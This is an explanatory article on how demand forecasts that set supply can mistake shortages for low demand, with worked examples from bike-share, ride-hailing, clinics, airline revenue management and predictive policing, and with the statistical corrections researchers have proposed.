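# Feedback loops in demand prediction: when under-served areas are forecast as low demand

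## How can a shortage of supply look like a lack of demand?

Demand prediction means using past records to estimate how much of a service people in each place will want in the next hour, month or year. Ride-hailing companies use it to position drivers, health services use it to decide how much medicine each clinic should get, and city governments similarly use complaint records to decide where to send repair crews. A feedback loop can arise when the forecast helps to set the supply, because the supply then limits what the next records can contain. An area that was short of vehicles or medicines may look in the records like one whose residents wanted few of them.

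In such a predict-and-allocate system, an organisation keeps records of use, such as trips taken or tablets dispensed. A forecasting model, which may be a neural network or a three-month average in a spreadsheet, uses those records to predict how much each area will use. An allocation rule then divides the supply among the areas, for example in proportion to their forecasts. Drivers, trucks or couriers deliver the supply. People use what has arrived, and the organisation records that use and forecasts again.

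*FairST* (Yan and Howe, 2019), a paper on fairer forecasting for bike-share and ride-hailing, gives a typical example of the forecasting step. Yan and Howe divided Seattle into one-kilometre squares, counted the shared bikes picked up in each square every hour, and trained a model to predict the next hour's count from the previous 168 hours. They used pickups as a proxy for demand because, as they noted, nobody has a record of true demand. Bike-share operators use such estimates to direct the trucks that move bikes from low-demand to high-demand areas. Sometimes a model affects its future training data even more directly. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes software that sorts complaints to New York City's government and selects which ones to escalate. Once the software was in use, its decisions would generate the outcome records that the city used to train the next version.

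### Observed demand, latent demand and need

Suppose that a school breakfast club buys food for 20 children and runs out every morning. The register shows 20 breakfasts. This is observed demand: what the records show. With plenty of food on the table, 35 children would come, and that figure is latent demand, what people would ask for if supply were adequate. Perhaps 50 children arrive at the school hungry enough for breakfast to do them good, including some who would stay away however much food there was, because their parents have never heard of the club or because they find it embarrassing. Those 50 are the need: what people would benefit from, whether or not they would ask for it. (The groups do not have to sit neatly inside one another. A few of the 35 may have eaten at home.)

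A caterer who orders next term's food from the register will order for 20, and next term's register will show 20 again.

Which of these quantities an organisation should aim at depends on its purpose. A bike-share company can reasonably aim at latent demand, but a health service also has to consider need, because some of the people who would benefit most from treatment do not ask for it.

### Four ways a shortage hides demand

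The simplest case is a stockout, a period when nothing is available at a place. People may arrive, find nothing and leave without appearing in the records. Statisticians call this censoring, meaning that demand beyond the available supply goes unrecorded. Paul, Flynn and Overney (2023) worked on this problem with planners in Providence, Rhode Island, in *Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility*. The city requires at least 5 per cent of each scooter operator's trips to take place in each of five regions. Operators frequently fell short, and the city wanted to know whether the cause was a lack of scooters or a lack of riders. Trip counts alone could not show which. They also put some demand in the wrong place, because a rider who walks to a scooter in another neighbourhood is counted there.

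When a station has bikes only part of the time, analysts have long made a rough estimate of demand by dividing the number of trips by the share of time that bikes were available. For example, six trips at a station that had bikes for half the day give an estimate of about twelve. This method can't estimate demand at a station that never has bikes, because it would mean dividing zero by zero.

A stockout on its own does not change what people want. Someone who wanted a scooter today will probably want one tomorrow, and if one is available, the trip will appear in the log. But repeated disappointment can lead people to stop making requests because they expect poor service. These missing requests are called discouraged demand. The Health Foundation's *Half of the public avoided contacting their GP about a health concern* (2026) reports a UK poll of 2,214 people, 48 per cent of whom had delayed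 or avoided contacting their general practice in the previous 12 months. Among those who avoided it, 30 per cent did not expect to be offered a suitable appointment and 17 per cent thought it would be too difficult to get through. A practice that measures demand by counting requests misses these patients. Not all of them were discouraged, since 27 per cent decided to manage the problem themselves or wait for it to go away, and some would surely have done so even if the service had been excellent.

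There is some evidence of the same effect from clinics. In the Dodoma region of Tanzania, Kuwawenaruwa, Wyss and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of medicines availability and stock-outs on household's utilization*, matched 577 households to local public health facilities and checked the facilities' stock records for 18 common medicines over three months. The odds that a household used health care were 3.49 times as high where there had been no stockouts. The estimate is very imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.02 to 12.04), and a survey at a single moment cannot show that having medicines in stock increased use, since a well-run clinic may have both better stocks and more patients. Health workers describe the effect more directly in *Healthcare providers perspectives on opportunities and challenges*, an interview study from Tanzania. They say that patients who find no medicines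 are often put off returning, and that those with money may go straight to a private pharmacy, where their demand no longer appears in the public clinic's records.

Some services learn of a problem only if somebody reports it. The number of reports about fallen trees therefore depends on both how many trees fall and the reporting rate, which is the share of incidents that people report or how quickly they report them. If residents report 60 of 100 fallen trees in one district and 20 of 100 in another, the second district appears to have a third as much damage as the first. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved that a researcher cannot separate the number of incidents from the reporting rate using only the city's own records with duplicate reports removed. Outside data on how often incidents occur can help but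 may be expensive to collect. Liu and colleagues instead used the duplicates, and found that some neighbourhoods report incidents three times as quickly as others, even after allowing for the type of incident. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes and more graduates. Police records also miss many crimes. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, which draws on a survey that asks US residents about crimes whether or not they told the police, found that almost half of violent victimisations were reported to the police. The share was 73 per cent for robbery and 24 per cent for rape and sexual assault.

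Demand can go unrecorded even without a shortage of service, because people who see a pothole may be too busy to report it or may not know whom to call. But the reporting rate can also depend on the service people get. *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, by Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, used nearly 400,000 reports to FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards complaints about potholes and broken streetlights to the local authority. A successful first report was associated with a 57 per cent increase in the probability of a second. This doesn't establish causation, since places with quick repairs may also have keener residents. Still, it is the pattern one would expect if neglect led people to stop reporting, which would mean that neglect changes people's behaviour as well as the records.

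The remaining way involves a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. Hospitals and insurers have no single measure of how ill each person is, but they have the bills. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that predicted costs, which US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they were sicker than White patients with the same score. The explanations Obermeyer and colleagues offer include barriers to reaching care, such as transport and the demands of a job, but also discrimination and mistrust, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to short supply.

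The usual check, comparing prediction accuracy across groups, does not expose the problem with a proxy. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision software before use, makes the general point that where barriers distort the use of care, a model can fit the recorded outcomes within each group and still give too low a score to the people with the most unmet need. The proxy hides illness without changing it. However, recorded costs also reflect changes in patients' behaviour, since a patient who has given up on the clinic no longer generates bills.

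Whether a shortage has hidden demand or changed behaviour matters most when supply improves. If people were still coming but leaving empty-handed, sales should rise within days of restocking. If they have stopped coming, sales may stay as low as before for the first few weeks, and a manager who concludes that demand is low may send the new stock elsewhere.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a city has two districts, Hillside and Riverside, whose residents would make the same number of bike trips if bikes were always available. At launch, the operator puts most of its bikes in Riverside, perhaps because the depot is there. Hillside's racks are empty by eight in the morning. People who arrive later walk, catch a bus or cross into Riverside to find a bike, so the log shows a modest number of trips for Hillside. The forecasting model learns only from the log, so it predicts a modest number for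 next month. The allocation rule sends bikes where the forecast is high, so Hillside's racks stay nearly empty. A few residents delete the app, and the new log shows no more Hillside trips than the old one.

At the end of that month, an engineer who compares the forecast with the trip records will find no error to correct. The model predicted few trips in Hillside, and few took place because there were not enough bikes for more. The gap between the districts may then widen, hold or close, depending on the allocation rule and the supply response, which is the percentage change in observed demand when an area's supply changes by one per cent.

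Yan and Howe describe a loop in which too low a forecast leads to too little supply, after which "racial and income disparities are misinterpreted in the model as lack of demand", and access shrinks further. Later transport papers repeat the idea. *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction* (2023) warns that under-prediction in disadvantaged neighbourhoods would limit service and so reduce ridership. In *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024) emphasise that residents become discouraged and give up on ride-hailing as service gets worse, which completes the loop.

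Zhao and Luo (2026), in *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility*, extend the argument from moving bikes to building stations, where a mistake lasts longer. In Manhattan, they count 22.8 bike-share stations per 10,000 residents in the richest fifth of neighbourhoods and 6.3 in the poorest. A feedback loop would produce a gap like that, but so would other things. For example, the new stations are concentrated in downtown and midtown, which are full of offices, and a count per resident leaves out everyone who commutes in. These papers give good reasons to expect a loop, but unequal service alone does not show that one exists.

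### When attention creates the records

Predictive policing has a feedback loop that is nearly the opposite of this one. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) mathematically models software that uses crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers discover incidents where they patrol, these incidents enter the records, and the software keeps sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. In the model, incidents reported by residents reduce the effect but don't remove it.

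In both loops, the organisation records more activity where it has a greater presence. A shortage causes demand to be undercounted in a neglected area, whose residents lose a service they want. Heavy patrolling, by contrast, makes the watched area look worse than others with the same amount of crime, and its residents get attention they may not want. Extra bikes in Hillside would bring its trip count closer to latent demand, whereas extra patrols in a closely watched neighbourhood would inflate its share of recorded crime.

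### Low demand can be real

Sometimes few people use a service because few people want it. Paul and colleagues point out that demand for scooters varies with the number of commuters and students nearby, the distance to public transport and the presence of bike lanes. A street with few commuters or students, no public transport nearby and no bike lanes can therefore be quiet without any forecasting error. Sending scooters there on the assumption of hidden demand leaves them idle and takes them away from people who would have used them.

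Guo and colleagues begin with a map of New York on which poorer areas have less ride-hailing demand. Poor service may explain some of this difference, but residents who cannot afford the fare will not order a car however many are available. Need may be high in such an area while latent demand at the current price is low. A larger fleet would not produce many more trips there, though a lower fare might.

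The Providence results suggest that short supply and low demand can both explain low trip counts in the same place. In part of the region where operators regularly missed the 5 per cent target, Paul and colleagues found that more than half of the map squares had estimated demand at least twice the recorded trip rate. Scooters were rarely available in those squares, but some people rode them when they were. The estimated demand was still much lower than in the city's busiest areas. Paul and colleagues suggest that steadier availability might raise it, but their data cover only one summer, when supply was not steady.

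## When does the gap between areas grow, hold steady or close?

Suppose Hillside and Riverside now have ride-hailing cars instead of bikes, and residents of each district want 100 rides a day. The operator has 160 cars, each able to serve one ride a day, and every night it divides them between the districts in proportion to the rides each district took. Nobody gives up on the service or crosses into the other district to find a car, so censoring is the only distortion.

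Riverside starts with 120 vehicles and Hillside with 40. On the first day, Riverside records 100 rides and has 20 idle vehicles, while Hillside records 40 rides. Riverside therefore accounts for 100 of the 140 recorded rides and gets 114 vehicles the next day, while Hillside gets 46. The next splits are 110 and 50, then 107 and 53, and the numbers gradually settle at 100 and 60. Every vehicle then serves a ride, so the recorded rides are also split 100 to 60, and the allocation rule keeps assigning vehicles in the same proportion.

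So the gap halves, from 80 vehicles to 40, and then stays there. Any split from 60/100 to 100/60 is stable, because both districts then use every vehicle they get. Which district ends up with fewer vehicles therefore depends on the starting split. If the operator had launched with 90 in Riverside and 70 in Hillside, it would still have 90 and 70 years later.

The operator can't see the problem in its headline figures, because all of these splits produce 160 rides a day. An even split leaves 20 people without a car in each district, while the 100/60 split leaves 40 without one in Hillside and nobody in Riverside. The log would also look the same if Hillside's residents wanted 140 rides instead of 100, so the district with the higher latent demand can have the lower forecast indefinitely.

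This result depends on how severe the shortage is, because under pure censoring the gap tends to close only when the shortage is mild. With 220 vehicles, a starting split of 180 and 40 reaches 110 each after four reallocations, because Riverside cannot use its surplus and Hillside's trip count keeps rising. Day-to-day variation in demand also helps close the gap. Suppose that each district wants 80 rides on half of its days and 120 on the other half, and that the operator again has 160 vehicles and allocates them by average trips. From a split of 100 and 60, Riverside's vehicles average 90 rides, because 20 of them stand idle on quiet days, while Hillside's are always busy. The split moves to 96 and 64, then 93 and 67, and eventually to 80 each. With only 120 vehicles, however, the drift stops at 80 and 40, since Riverside can use all of its 80 even on a quiet day.

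### What the supply response does

Real residents do give up, and real districts differ. A more general condition brings in the supply response. It is this reference's own illustration and not a published result. Suppose that an area's observed demand equals a constant times its supply raised to the power e, where e is the supply response. The constant stands for everything about the area apart from supply, such as how many people live there. If supply follows observed demand, each round of forecasting and allocation changes the ratio of Hillside's supply to Riverside's, r, as follows:

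new r = k × r^e

Here k is Hillside's constant divided by Riverside's. It would equal the ratio of their logged trips if both districts had the same number of vehicles.

Suppose first that the districts are alike, so k = 1, and that Hillside starts with half as many vehicles as Riverside. The gap grows if e is above 1, the ratio stays constant if e is exactly 1, and the gap closes if e is below 1. When e is above 1, a 10 per cent cut in vehicles reduces Hillside's trips by more than 10 per cent, so the next allocation makes a larger cut. In the first example, one fewer vehicle meant one fewer ride in either district, so e was 1 and the splits stayed constant.

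When the districts differ slightly, the loop magnifies the difference. Suppose k is 0.9, so that with equal supply Hillside would record 90 trips for every 100 in Riverside, and e is 0.8. The ratio of Hillside's supply to Riverside's starts at 1 and falls to 0.9 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.77 after three. It settles at 0.9^5, or about 0.59, where the power is 1/(1 − e). A true difference of 10 per cent becomes a 41 per cent difference in service, even though the same value of e would make a gap between equal districts fade.

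| Supply response (e) | Equal districts (k = 1): ratio after five rounds, starting from 0.5 | Hillside's demand 10 per cent lower (k = 0.9): final ratio, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0 |

When e is above 1, the outcome again depends on how many vehicles each area starts with. With e = 1.2 and k = 0.9, Hillside avoids decline only if it starts with more than 1.69 times as many vehicles as Riverside.

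Discouraged demand is the obvious reason for a supply response above 1. If fewer cars mean longer waits, some residents will stop opening the app, and trips will fall by more than the number of cars. Spare capacity lowers the response, because an extra car in a district that already has enough adds almost no trips. So e is unlikely to stay above 1 indefinitely. As Riverside gains vehicles, it approaches its latent demand and its response falls towards zero. Residents may take months to abandon a service, so an operator that measures e from one week to the next could find a figure well below 1 and miss a slower decline.

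*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a similar condition for models whose predictions change the data on which engineers later retrain them. According to its main convergence theorem, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it, repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The theorem requires the sensitivity of the data, ε, to be smaller than γ/β, where γ is the minimum curvature of the function that measures the model's errors and β limits how fast that function's slope can change. If the assumptions fail, the theorem no longer guarantees convergence, but the process may still converge. A stable model can also produce a bad outcome. It is the best fit to the data it generates, as Hillside's 0.59 is, but another model might generate better data.

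Both conditions ignore chance, which matters when records are few. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira, 2018) analyses a process in which balls arrive one at a time and a bin that holds n balls gets the next one with probability proportional to n^p. If p is above 1, one bin eventually gets every new ball. If p is 1, chance determines a lasting split between the bins, and if p is below 1, their shares even out. These thresholds match those for e, but here the records accumulate, and a long history can make even a self-correcting process very slow. With two bins and p = 1/4, the time it takes a bin that starts well behind to first gain the lead grows with the cube of the initial number of balls, so starting with ten times as many balls makes the wait roughly a thousand times as long.

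### Rules that favour the top forecast

So far supply has been proportional to the forecast. Many organisations concentrate it instead, for example by serving only the areas at the top of a ranking. In the illustration, a rule that makes supply proportional to the forecast raised to a power a changes the condition to

new r = (k × r^e)^a

and the gap between equal areas then grows whenever a × e is above 1. A supply response of 0.8, harmless to equal districts under a proportional rule, becomes 1.6 if the operator squares the forecasts.

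Squaring also makes the first example unstable. If Riverside starts with 85 vehicles and Hillside with 75, and each again has demand for 100 rides, the next splits are 90 and 70, 100 and 60, 117 and 43, and 135 and 25. After six reallocations, Riverside has 159 vehicles and Hillside has one. By then, 59 of Riverside's vehicles are idle and total rides have fallen from 160 to about 101. An operator that looked at idle time would notice the problem, but one that looked only at forecast accuracy in each district might not.

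A ranking with a cut-off has much the same effect, and it can create a pattern that was not in the forecast. Semsar, Waters and colleagues make this point in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) about an earlier simulation by Chapman and co-authors, which sent police to only the ten top-ranked areas. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 simulated days, and Chapman and co-authors attributed them to the forecasting model. But with police in only ten areas, hot spots would have appeared even if the model had rated all the areas alike, so it is hard to tell whether the model or the shortage of police caused them.

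### The airline spiral-down

Airlines are a well-studied example of how forecasts can reduce the sales they are meant to predict. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, set out the conditions under which an airline that learns from its own sales will reserve fewer and fewer seats for full-fare passengers. Their model covers fare classes on a single flight, not areas, but it shows how a wrong assumption and regular updates can together produce this kind of decline.

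The airline sells the same seats at two fares and sets a protection level, the number of seats it holds back for full-fare passengers. It sells cheap tickets until only those seats remain. Under Littlewood's rule (1972), it protects one more seat as long as the full fare, multiplied by the chance of selling that seat at the full fare, exceeds the cheap fare. With fares of 400 and 100, the airline keeps protecting seats until that chance drops to a quarter, so it holds enough seats to cover full-fare demand on three flights out of four.

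Some customers will pay the full fare if they have to but buy the cheap ticket when they can, so full-fare sales depend on how many cheap seats the airline offers. The rule assumes instead that full-fare demand is a fixed property of the market and that each customer wants one kind of ticket. After each flight, the airline counts its full-fare sales (or requests), updates its estimate of full-fare demand and resets the protection level. If it offers a few more cheap seats, flexible customers take them, full-fare sales drop, and the airline concludes that it has been protecting too many seats.

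*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a master's thesis based on the 2006 paper, gives the example of a flight with 60 seats and 50 customers, all of whom would pay 400 but prefer to pay 100. The airline begins, correctly, by protecting all 60 seats, and earns 20,000. It sees 50 full-fare customers, so it protects 50 seats on the next flight. Ten customers then get the cheap seats, 40 pay in full, and revenue drops to 17,000. The airline sets each new protection level from all of its past observations, so the early high figures slow the decline. The level stays at 50 for three flights, at 40 for 12 and at 30 for 48. By the 257th flight, everybody pays 100 and revenue is 5,000.

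For Eijken's airline, the error comes from the assumption about how customers choose. Censoring cannot be the cause, because the airline sees every customer, including any who arrive after the flight is full. The standard repair, correcting the sales figures for sold-out flights, would therefore change nothing.

Whether the protection level falls depends on demand, the fares and the forecast. According to Cooper and colleagues' results, as Eijken restates them, when all customers are flexible and their number is known, the level falls to zero if there are fewer customers than seats. If the numbers are equal, it stays where it started, unless the airline began by protecting more seats than the plane has. If there are more customers than seats, it rises until everyone who gets a seat pays the full fare. With random demand, the ratio of the fares and the shape of the forecast also matter. If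 the average number of full-fare requests equals the current protection level and the airline forecasts with a normal distribution, the level will decline when the cheap fare is more than half the full fare. Littlewood's rule then protects fewer seats than the average forecast, and the next observations centre on that lower number, so the level keeps falling. With an exponential distribution, the threshold is about 37 per cent of the full fare. Cheap fares above these thresholds are quite realistic.

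Updating a wrong model from sales data can do more damage than leaving it alone. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in a conference paper with the same title as the later article, simulated a flight with 100 seats, a full fare of 1 and a cheap fare of 0.7. About 150 customers arrive. A third buy only at the cheap fare, a third buy only at the full fare, and a third are flexible. The manager wrongly believes that no customers are flexible. The best protection level (the number of seats held for full-fare customers) is 95. A manager who trusted the wrong model and ignored the data would choose 70, which is tolerable. A manager who kept updating the model from sales ended up at the worst possible level.

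A similar decline can occur in stock control. Lee, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2012), in *Newsvendor-type models with decision-dependent uncertainty*, extended the analysis to problems such as how many newspapers to order. They proved that the process can settle on a model that appears consistent with the observed data but leads to arbitrarily bad decisions. In stock control, censoring alone can cause the decline. When a shop treats sales as demand, its old stock levels affect its new ones, a problem that *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) identifies in a standard ordering method. Suppose that a shop's customers want 80 items in half of the weeks and 120 in the other half, and that the shop orders its latest average sales. Its stock will fall from 100 to 90, then 85, and on towards 80, the demand in its quiet weeks. The same variation helped Hillside because the fleet was fixed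 and the vehicles that Riverside could not use went there, but a shop that orders for itself has nothing similar to offset the decline.

*Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) shows stock levels deteriorating in this way in a simulation, but calls the result unrealistic because any inventory manager would adjust the forecast by hand. That is a fair objection to all of these models, but it is weaker where software resets thousands of stock levels overnight and nobody looks at most of them.

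The airline result should not serve as direct evidence about neighbourhoods, because the airline's full-fare customers lose nothing. They buy a cheaper ticket for the same plane, and the airline records them under that fare instead. The nearest equivalent in a city is the Hillside resident who walks to Riverside for a bike, but that resident gets a worse service, and others may not travel at all.

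### Patrols and the urn

Police patrols need a different model because a patrol creates records, whereas a shortage of vehicles prevents them. Ensign and colleagues represent the process with an urn of red and black balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded incident in neighbourhood A, and each black ball for one in neighbourhood B. Each day the department draws a ball at random and sends its single officer to the corresponding neighbourhood. It then puts the ball back and, if the officer discovers a crime, adds another of the same colour. The aim is for each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

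The assumptions favour the software. The officer is unprejudiced and discovers crime at the neighbourhood's true rate, which the patrols do not change. The forecast uses only the counts.

Even so, the urn's mix does not converge to the true split of crime. If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. An urn that starts with three red balls and one black will end up three-quarters red on average, though any particular urn may end up with almost any mix. This is the random counterpart of the frozen splits between Hillside and Riverside.

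If the crime rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate, with probability 1. This happens even with rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. The number of new balls of each colour depends on the crime rate multiplied by the number of visits, and the visits already depend on the balls. B's count therefore grows by a slightly larger proportion than A's, and nothing offsets the difference. In terms of the earlier condition, e is 1 and k is 10/11.

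The gap can take a very long time to grow, though. Ignoring chance, A's count grows as the 10/11 power of B's. If each neighbourhood starts with ten recorded incidents, B will need about 20,000 before it has twice as many as A, which would take centuries at one patrol a day. The drift is much faster where crime rates differ more and incidents are frequent. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and let old records gradually drop out of the urn. An accurate split would have sent 56.7 per cent of patrols to the first area, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100 per cent.

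Residents' reports limit the gap because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If discovered and reported incidents carry equal weight and residents of both areas report at the true rate, Ensign and colleagues' equation puts the Oakland split at about 60 per cent. That is higher than the correct 56.7 per cent but far below 100. If reports carried only a tenth of the weight, the same equation would give about 78 per cent. The effect also depends on both neighbourhoods reporting crime equally readily, which real neighbourhoods often do not.

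Semsar and colleagues tested the loop using recorded crimes in Baltimore. They simulated 300 days of patrols, with 40 or 400 officers, and compared PredPol, a commercial forecasting system, with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many recent crimes. Each officer present had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a crime, so one officer would detect half of the crimes in a neighbourhood and a second would add only a quarter. These diminishing returns ought to hold back the loop, as a supply response below 1 does. In the example that Semsar and colleagues map, where residents also reported 40 per cent of crimes, patrols still became more concentrated by the last day.

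Semsar and colleagues' comparison suggests that simpler methods can produce the loop too. PredPol treated the races more equally than hot-spot policing on average, but its bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might have reversed the ranking. The length of the crime record also mattered. A hot-spot method that used a year of records changed the distribution of patrols among neighbourhoods more slowly than the other methods in six of the eight settings. In some settings, White neighbourhoods got the larger average share of officers, the opposite of the expected bias. Because the study had to treat recorded crime as if it were all crime, its results are better evidence of how the methods behave than of how much over-policing there is in Baltimore.

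### Correcting the records

If officers go to A on 90 per cent of days and to B on the rest, they will discover nine times as many incidents in A even when the crime rates are equal. Ensign and colleagues' correction, which is based on the urn model, therefore discards a share of each area's discovered incidents equal to the share of days police go there. Over 1,000 days with a crime rate of 10 per cent in both places, officers would discover 90 incidents in A and ten in B. The department drops 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's, which leaves nine from each.

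In the urn model, the correction is to draw a second ball after each discovery and add the new one only if the two draws differ in colour. If x is the share of red balls, which represent area A, then A gains balls at the rate x × (A's crime rate) × (1 − x), and B at the rate (1 − x) × (B's crime rate) × x. Both rates contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. Reported incidents do not depend on patrols, so the correction gives them full weight, even on days when the officer is elsewhere.

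A police department could apply this filter without access to the forecasting software, since it changes only the inputs. Ensign and colleagues tried it on a version of PredPol with the Oakland data, in 300 simulated years for each pair of areas. Without the filter, the patrol shares fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right level. The shares fluctuated around the correct level once the filter was added, although the forecasts were still noisy. Some noise is inevitable because the filter discards most of the department's records (82 out of 100 in the example above). The filter also relies on discoveries and reports tracking true crime, and Ensign and colleagues accept that it might not work otherwise.

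The same correction would not solve the problem in Hillside, because reweighting can adjust for how often someone looked but cannot recover requests that were never recorded. When the vehicles are split 100 and 60, dividing each district's rides by its vehicles gives one ride per vehicle in both, which correctly suggests that Hillside is no quieter than Riverside. But the figure would still be one ride per vehicle if Hillside's residents wanted 140 rides, or 400.

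For censored records, it is better to treat a sold-out day as evidence that demand was "at least 60" instead of "exactly 60". Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) built an allocation method on this idea in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*. An organisation divides scarce units among groups and sees only how many are used, which is the smaller of the number sent and the number of people who could have used them. The method assumes that the number of such people varies from day to day according to a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. It finds the average that best explains all the days, sold out or not, allocates accordingly and repeats. Elzayn and colleagues proved that the estimates approach the true averages, and that the allocation approaches the best one that gives people in every group a nearly equal chance of being served. A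 split of 100 and 60 fails that standard, because everyone in Riverside gets a car but only 60 per cent of people in Hillside do.

The proof requires the method to send every group at least some units, because a group that gets none produces no information and its estimate could stay wrong forever. It also needs the Poisson assumption, or something like it, to infer how much demand went unmet when supply ran out. Elzayn and colleagues showed that without any such assumption, no method can guarantee a fair result unless it floods each group in turn with supply, an extreme form of exploration.

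### Conditions and omissions

The table lists the conditions for each model. Where a model has no areas, "gap" refers to the quantity that it tracks instead.

| Model | Gap grows | Gap holds | Gap closes | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two districts, censoring only, proportional rule | Never | Both districts use every vehicle every day | Some vehicles stand idle in the better-served district; closure is partial if the shortage is severe | Discouraged demand, trips across the boundary, fares |
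| Supply response, equal areas | e above 1 | e equal to 1 | e below 1 | Delays in people's reactions, and changes in e as an area fills up |
| Airline protection levels (Cooper and colleagues), all customers flexible and their number known | Level falls if there are fewer customers than seats | Customers equal seats | Level rises if there are more customers than seats | Places, managers who override the forecast, customers who learn to wait for cheap tickets |
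| Urn with discovered incidents only (Ensign and colleagues) | Crime rates differ | Rates are equal; chance and the starting records set the split | Only with the correction | Any effect of patrols on crime or on residents' willingness to report it |
| Censored allocation with a Poisson model (Elzayn and colleagues) | Not in the long run | Only temporarily, while estimates are poor | Estimates improve and every group gets some supply | People whose demand changes because of the service they get |

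The last omission matters most for under-served areas. None of these models lets residents lose faith in a service and stop asking for it, except the supply-response illustration, which reduces this effect to a single number. Field data are needed to measure how strong the effect is, and its strength could determine whether the gap in a real city shrinks or grows.

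## Do ride-hailing forecasts lead to less service in poorer neighbourhoods?

Ride-hailing companies forecast demand minutes or hours ahead and use the forecasts to position empty cars, so an area with a low forecast could lose service within hours. In Chicago, standard forecasting models underestimated demand in Black and low-income neighbourhoods, and researchers narrowed the gap with little loss of measured accuracy. It is much less clear whether such forecasts have reduced service in any real city. The most detailed evidence on actual trips comes from Los Angeles, where Lyft users in poorer areas took more trips than users in richer ones.

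### How a forecast moves empty cars

A ride-hailing company divides the city into zones and estimates how many requests each will produce in the next few minutes. If it expects a zone to have more requests than free cars, it tries to move idle cars there, which transport researchers call rebalancing. If drivers are self-employed, the company can only offer them the move. In the platform that *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) simulates, drivers choose which offers to accept, and the pay for moving rises with the shortage of cars in the destination zone. If a company calculates that shortage from a forecast that is too low, it makes fewer offers to move there and offers less pay for each.

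Every five minutes, the rebalancing model in Guo and colleagues' study plans for the next half hour. It chooses the moves that minimise the sum of the distance empty cars drive to new zones, the distance between passengers and their assigned cars, and a penalty for every forecast request that no car can serve. A request missing from the forecast carries no penalty, so sending a car to wait for it only adds empty miles to the total.

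A low forecast does not always leave people without a car, because cars also arrive to drop off passengers, and residents can get one from the next zone if they are willing to wait longer. The harm should be greatest when cars are scarce across the city, in places far from the busy centre, and at times when few trips end there. According to *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction*, Chicago's Black communities have only a morning peak in ride-hailing, while other areas also have one in the evening. Most people are leaving residential districts in the morning, so residents probably depend more on cars that the company sends or drivers choose to bring.

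### Forecasting equal demand per head

In *Fairness-Aware Demand Prediction for New Mobility*, Yan and Howe (2020) extended their 2019 FairST model. They tested it on 1.6 million shared-bike trips in Seattle and 1.4 million trips with RideAustin, a ride-hailing service in Austin, Texas. The model is a neural network with three branches. The first treats the past week's trips as a video, in which each hour is a frame and each grid square is a pixel. The second uses map features, such as bike lanes and steep slopes, and the third uses the weather. The network combines the three branches to make its forecast.

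Engineers normally train such a model to make its errors as small as possible. Yan and Howe added a penalty for unequal forecasts:

total loss = average absolute error + λ × fairness loss

The number λ sets how heavily the inequality counts. The fairness loss is the gap between two groups' forecast demand per head, whichever group is ahead, divided by the total recorded demand in that hour. Yan and Howe defined the gap in two ways. For the region-based fairness gap (RFG), they labelled each square as advantaged or disadvantaged by comparing it with the city average, for example on the share of residents who are White:

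RFG = (Σ ŷ ÷ Σ p over advantaged squares) − (Σ ŷ ÷ Σ p over disadvantaged squares)

Here ŷ is a square's average forecast and p is its share of the city's population. The individual-based fairness gap (IFG) takes account of the mix of people within each square:

IFG = (Σ ŷw⁺ ÷ Σ pw⁺) − (Σ ŷw⁻ ÷ Σ pw⁻)

Both sums now cover the whole city, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the shares of each square's residents who belong to the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. If the model forecasts 100 bikes for a square where 30 per cent of residents are White, the formula assigns 30 of those bikes to White residents.

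Suppose a city has two squares with equal populations. The first is 80 per cent White and has a forecast of 60 trips an hour, and the second is 40 per cent White and has a forecast of 40. The RFG is 60/0.5 − 40/0.5, or 40 trips an hour, scaled up as if each group made up the whole city. The IFG is only about 17, because both squares have White and non-White residents.

Without a fairness penalty, FairST's forecasts for Seattle had a racial RFG of 83. A strong penalty reduced it to 11 but raised the average error from 0.38 to 0.40 trips per square per hour, about 5 per cent. In Austin, the penalty reduced the RFG from 76 to almost zero but raised the average error from 0.47 to 0.52, about 11 per cent. Yan and Howe report that FairST closes most of the gap and is still more accurate than leading models that ignore fairness. It was more accurate than the models they tested it against, but most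 of that advantage came from the extra map and weather data.

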